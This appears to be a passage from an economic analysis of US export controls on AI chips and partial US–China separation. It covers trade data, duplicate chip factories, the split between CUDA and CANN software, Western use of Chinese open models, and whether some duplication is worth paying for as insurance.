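Serfaty and Stumpner found that higher trade costs hurt members of the two blocs two to four times as much as tariffs of the same size, because tariffs raise money for the government. Like higher trade costs, a refused licence raises no revenue.

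### What trade data show

Chip trade has changed most at the top of the market, where China's share of Nvidia's revenue has more than halved since fiscal 2024. China's total chip imports fell much less. Chinese customs recorded about $416 billion in 2022, $349 billion in 2023 and $386 billion in 2024. The fall in 2023 coincided with a worldwide slump in demand for phones and computers, and imports partly recovered while the controls were getting tighter.

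Equipment trade between the blocs grew, partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines. The stockpiling may be an early sign of separation, but it also made those factories dependent on foreign parts and servicing for years.

Trade through third countries makes the American and Chinese markets look more separate than they are. *Global Supply Chain Reallocation and Shift under Triple Crises* (Luo, Kang and Di, 2025) tracked monthly trade in all goods from 2016 to 2023. As American imports from China fell, those from Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia rose in many industries. China's exports to those countries rose too, often in the same industries. American buyers had changed their direct suppliers, but those suppliers still relied on China.

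This matches a prediction by Conteduca and colleagues, who expect blocs to depend on each other less directly and more indirectly. Supply chains would become longer and harder to monitor, making export controls harder to enforce.

Luo and colleagues mostly captured the effects of tariffs, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. By contrast, the flow of AI servers through Malaysia carries American technology towards China. Total trade statistics combine the two, so a rise in Malaysia's trade with both powers is weak evidence about the chip controls unless servers are counted separately.

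### Duplicate factories

TSMC is building chip factories in Arizona and has announced plans to invest $165 billion there. The factories have begun making 4-nanometre chips, including some for Nvidia, that once came only from Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. That difference is a fairly direct measure of what customers pay for duplicating production, though American subsidies cover part of the factories' cost.

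The export controls did not cause most of this. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, more than two years before the AI chip rules. Congress offered $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies in August 2022, and the threat of chip tariffs gave companies another reason to build. American officials mainly feared that China might attack or blockade Taiwan.

The link to export controls is stronger in China, where SMIC makes processors that Huawei would probably still order from TSMC if it could. The factories that make these processors duplicate ones in Taiwan and produce worse chips at a higher cost. But China has also built many factories for older chips, which its companies could buy abroad without a licence.

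A complete set of factories in every region would be far more expensive. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated that it would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. Applied to the $630.5 billion of chips sold in 2024, the higher prices would cost buyers:

$630.5 billion × 35% ≈ $221 billion a year

$630.5 billion × 65% ≈ $410 billion a year

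That is about 0.2% to 0.4% of world output. The industry has a reason to emphasise the cost of separation, and buyers would respond to higher prices by using fewer chips. Still, the estimate roughly indicates what self-sufficiency would cost if every region wanted it.

### Two kinds of AI software

Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2006. Engineers have since used it to write thousands of small programs that do the basic calculations of AI. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A program written directly for CUDA does not run on Huawei's chips, so engineers have to rewrite it and then find out why it is slow.

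Most researchers write in PyTorch, a free toolkit that started at Meta, rather than directly in Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN. PyTorch passes the work to CUDA or, with an adapter, to CANN, so a finished model can move between the two more easily than the programs that trained it. In September 2025, for example, DeepSeek released an experimental model that ran on both companies' chips from the first day.

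The split is real but partial, and some of it comes from ordinary competition. AMD's own system, ROCm, has also struggled to attract programmers away from CUDA. The controls add a large group of customers who cannot simply choose Nvidia. As those customers help to improve CANN, it becomes harder to leave, like the payment system in Clayton and colleagues' model. Huawei said in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code, which could bring in programmers outside China. If important new methods worked well on one system but took months to reach the other, that would be a sign of a deeper split.

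### Chinese models in the West

AI models cross borders more easily than chips do, but mostly out of China. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based, from using its models.

Western companies use Chinese open models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times while another runs a single copy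 for millions of people.

This is good evidence against a complete split in AI research. It may also be partly a result of the controls, because a Chinese company that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers can still gain influence by giving its model away for them to run on their own Nvidia hardware. But Meta was publishing its models for similar competitive reasons without any shortage of chips, so the controls are at most one cause.

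The OECD reported in 2023 that scientific collaboration between the United States and China had begun to decline. The pandemic, visa refusals and American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties all came before the AI chip rules, so it would be wrong to blame those rules for starting the decline.

### Separating the controls from everything else

Tariffs mainly reduce what the United States buys from China, while export controls reduce what it and its allies sell there. A fall in American imports of Chinese furniture is therefore not evidence about chip controls. Subsidies explain much of the factory building on both sides, and Beijing's purchasing rules keep out some chips that Washington would now allow. Washington caused the halt in H20 sales in April 2025, but by the autumn Beijing was the main cause.

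These causes are hard to separate in broad studies. ITIF's *US Export Controls Reduce Foreign Direct Investment by 13 Percent* (2024) summarises a Japanese study of 89 countries between 2016 and 2022, which also found losses in exports and consumer welfare. Only the last three months followed the October 2022 rules, so the study mostly measured the effects of earlier restrictions.

A better test would compare controlled products with similar uncontrolled ones, as Liu and colleagues did for the 2007 rule. If Chinese suppliers gained ground just as fast in uncontrolled etching machines as in controlled ones, Beijing's own policy would be the more likely cause. Much faster gains in controlled machines would suggest that the controls caused more of the shift. Researchers would also have to allow for Chinese buyers who replaced uncontrolled machines because they feared a future rule.

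### Is some duplication worth paying for?

Supporters of the controls can accept that duplication is wasteful and still defend it as insurance. A second factory costs money every year and may never be needed, but it could be extremely valuable if war closed the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spare chip factories cost Western countries an extra $50 billion a year. A blockade of Taiwan would cost them $2 trillion without the spare factories and $1 trillion with them. The factories would then pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a blockade was above 5%:

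$50 billion ÷ ($2 trillion − $1 trillion) = 5%

The argument for duplicating chip production is strongest when the duplication is limited. Clayton and colleagues found that a small second source removes much of a supplier's power, so the first spare factory is worth more than the fifth. Copying the whole supply chain in every region would cost far more, and each copy would add less safety than the one before.

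Duplicating chip production is easier to justify in the United States than in China, where the export controls encourage it. Unlike a factory in Arizona, which protects American buyers, a factory in Shanghai protects Chinese buyers from American pressure. To justify accepting this, Washington has to argue that denying China the best chips in the meantime is worth more than the leverage the United States will later lose.

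Whether the delay to China justifies its economic cost depends partly on how long it lasts and what it prevents. Its length depends on whether SMIC and CXMT can make advanced chips and memory in volume by 2028 or only well after 2030. A long delay to China's commercial data centres adds less security than its supporters expect if Chinese military laboratories can do their most important work on a few hundred smuggled chips. But if military uses require tens of thousands of the best chips, the same delay could easily justify losing a few tenths of a per cent of world output.
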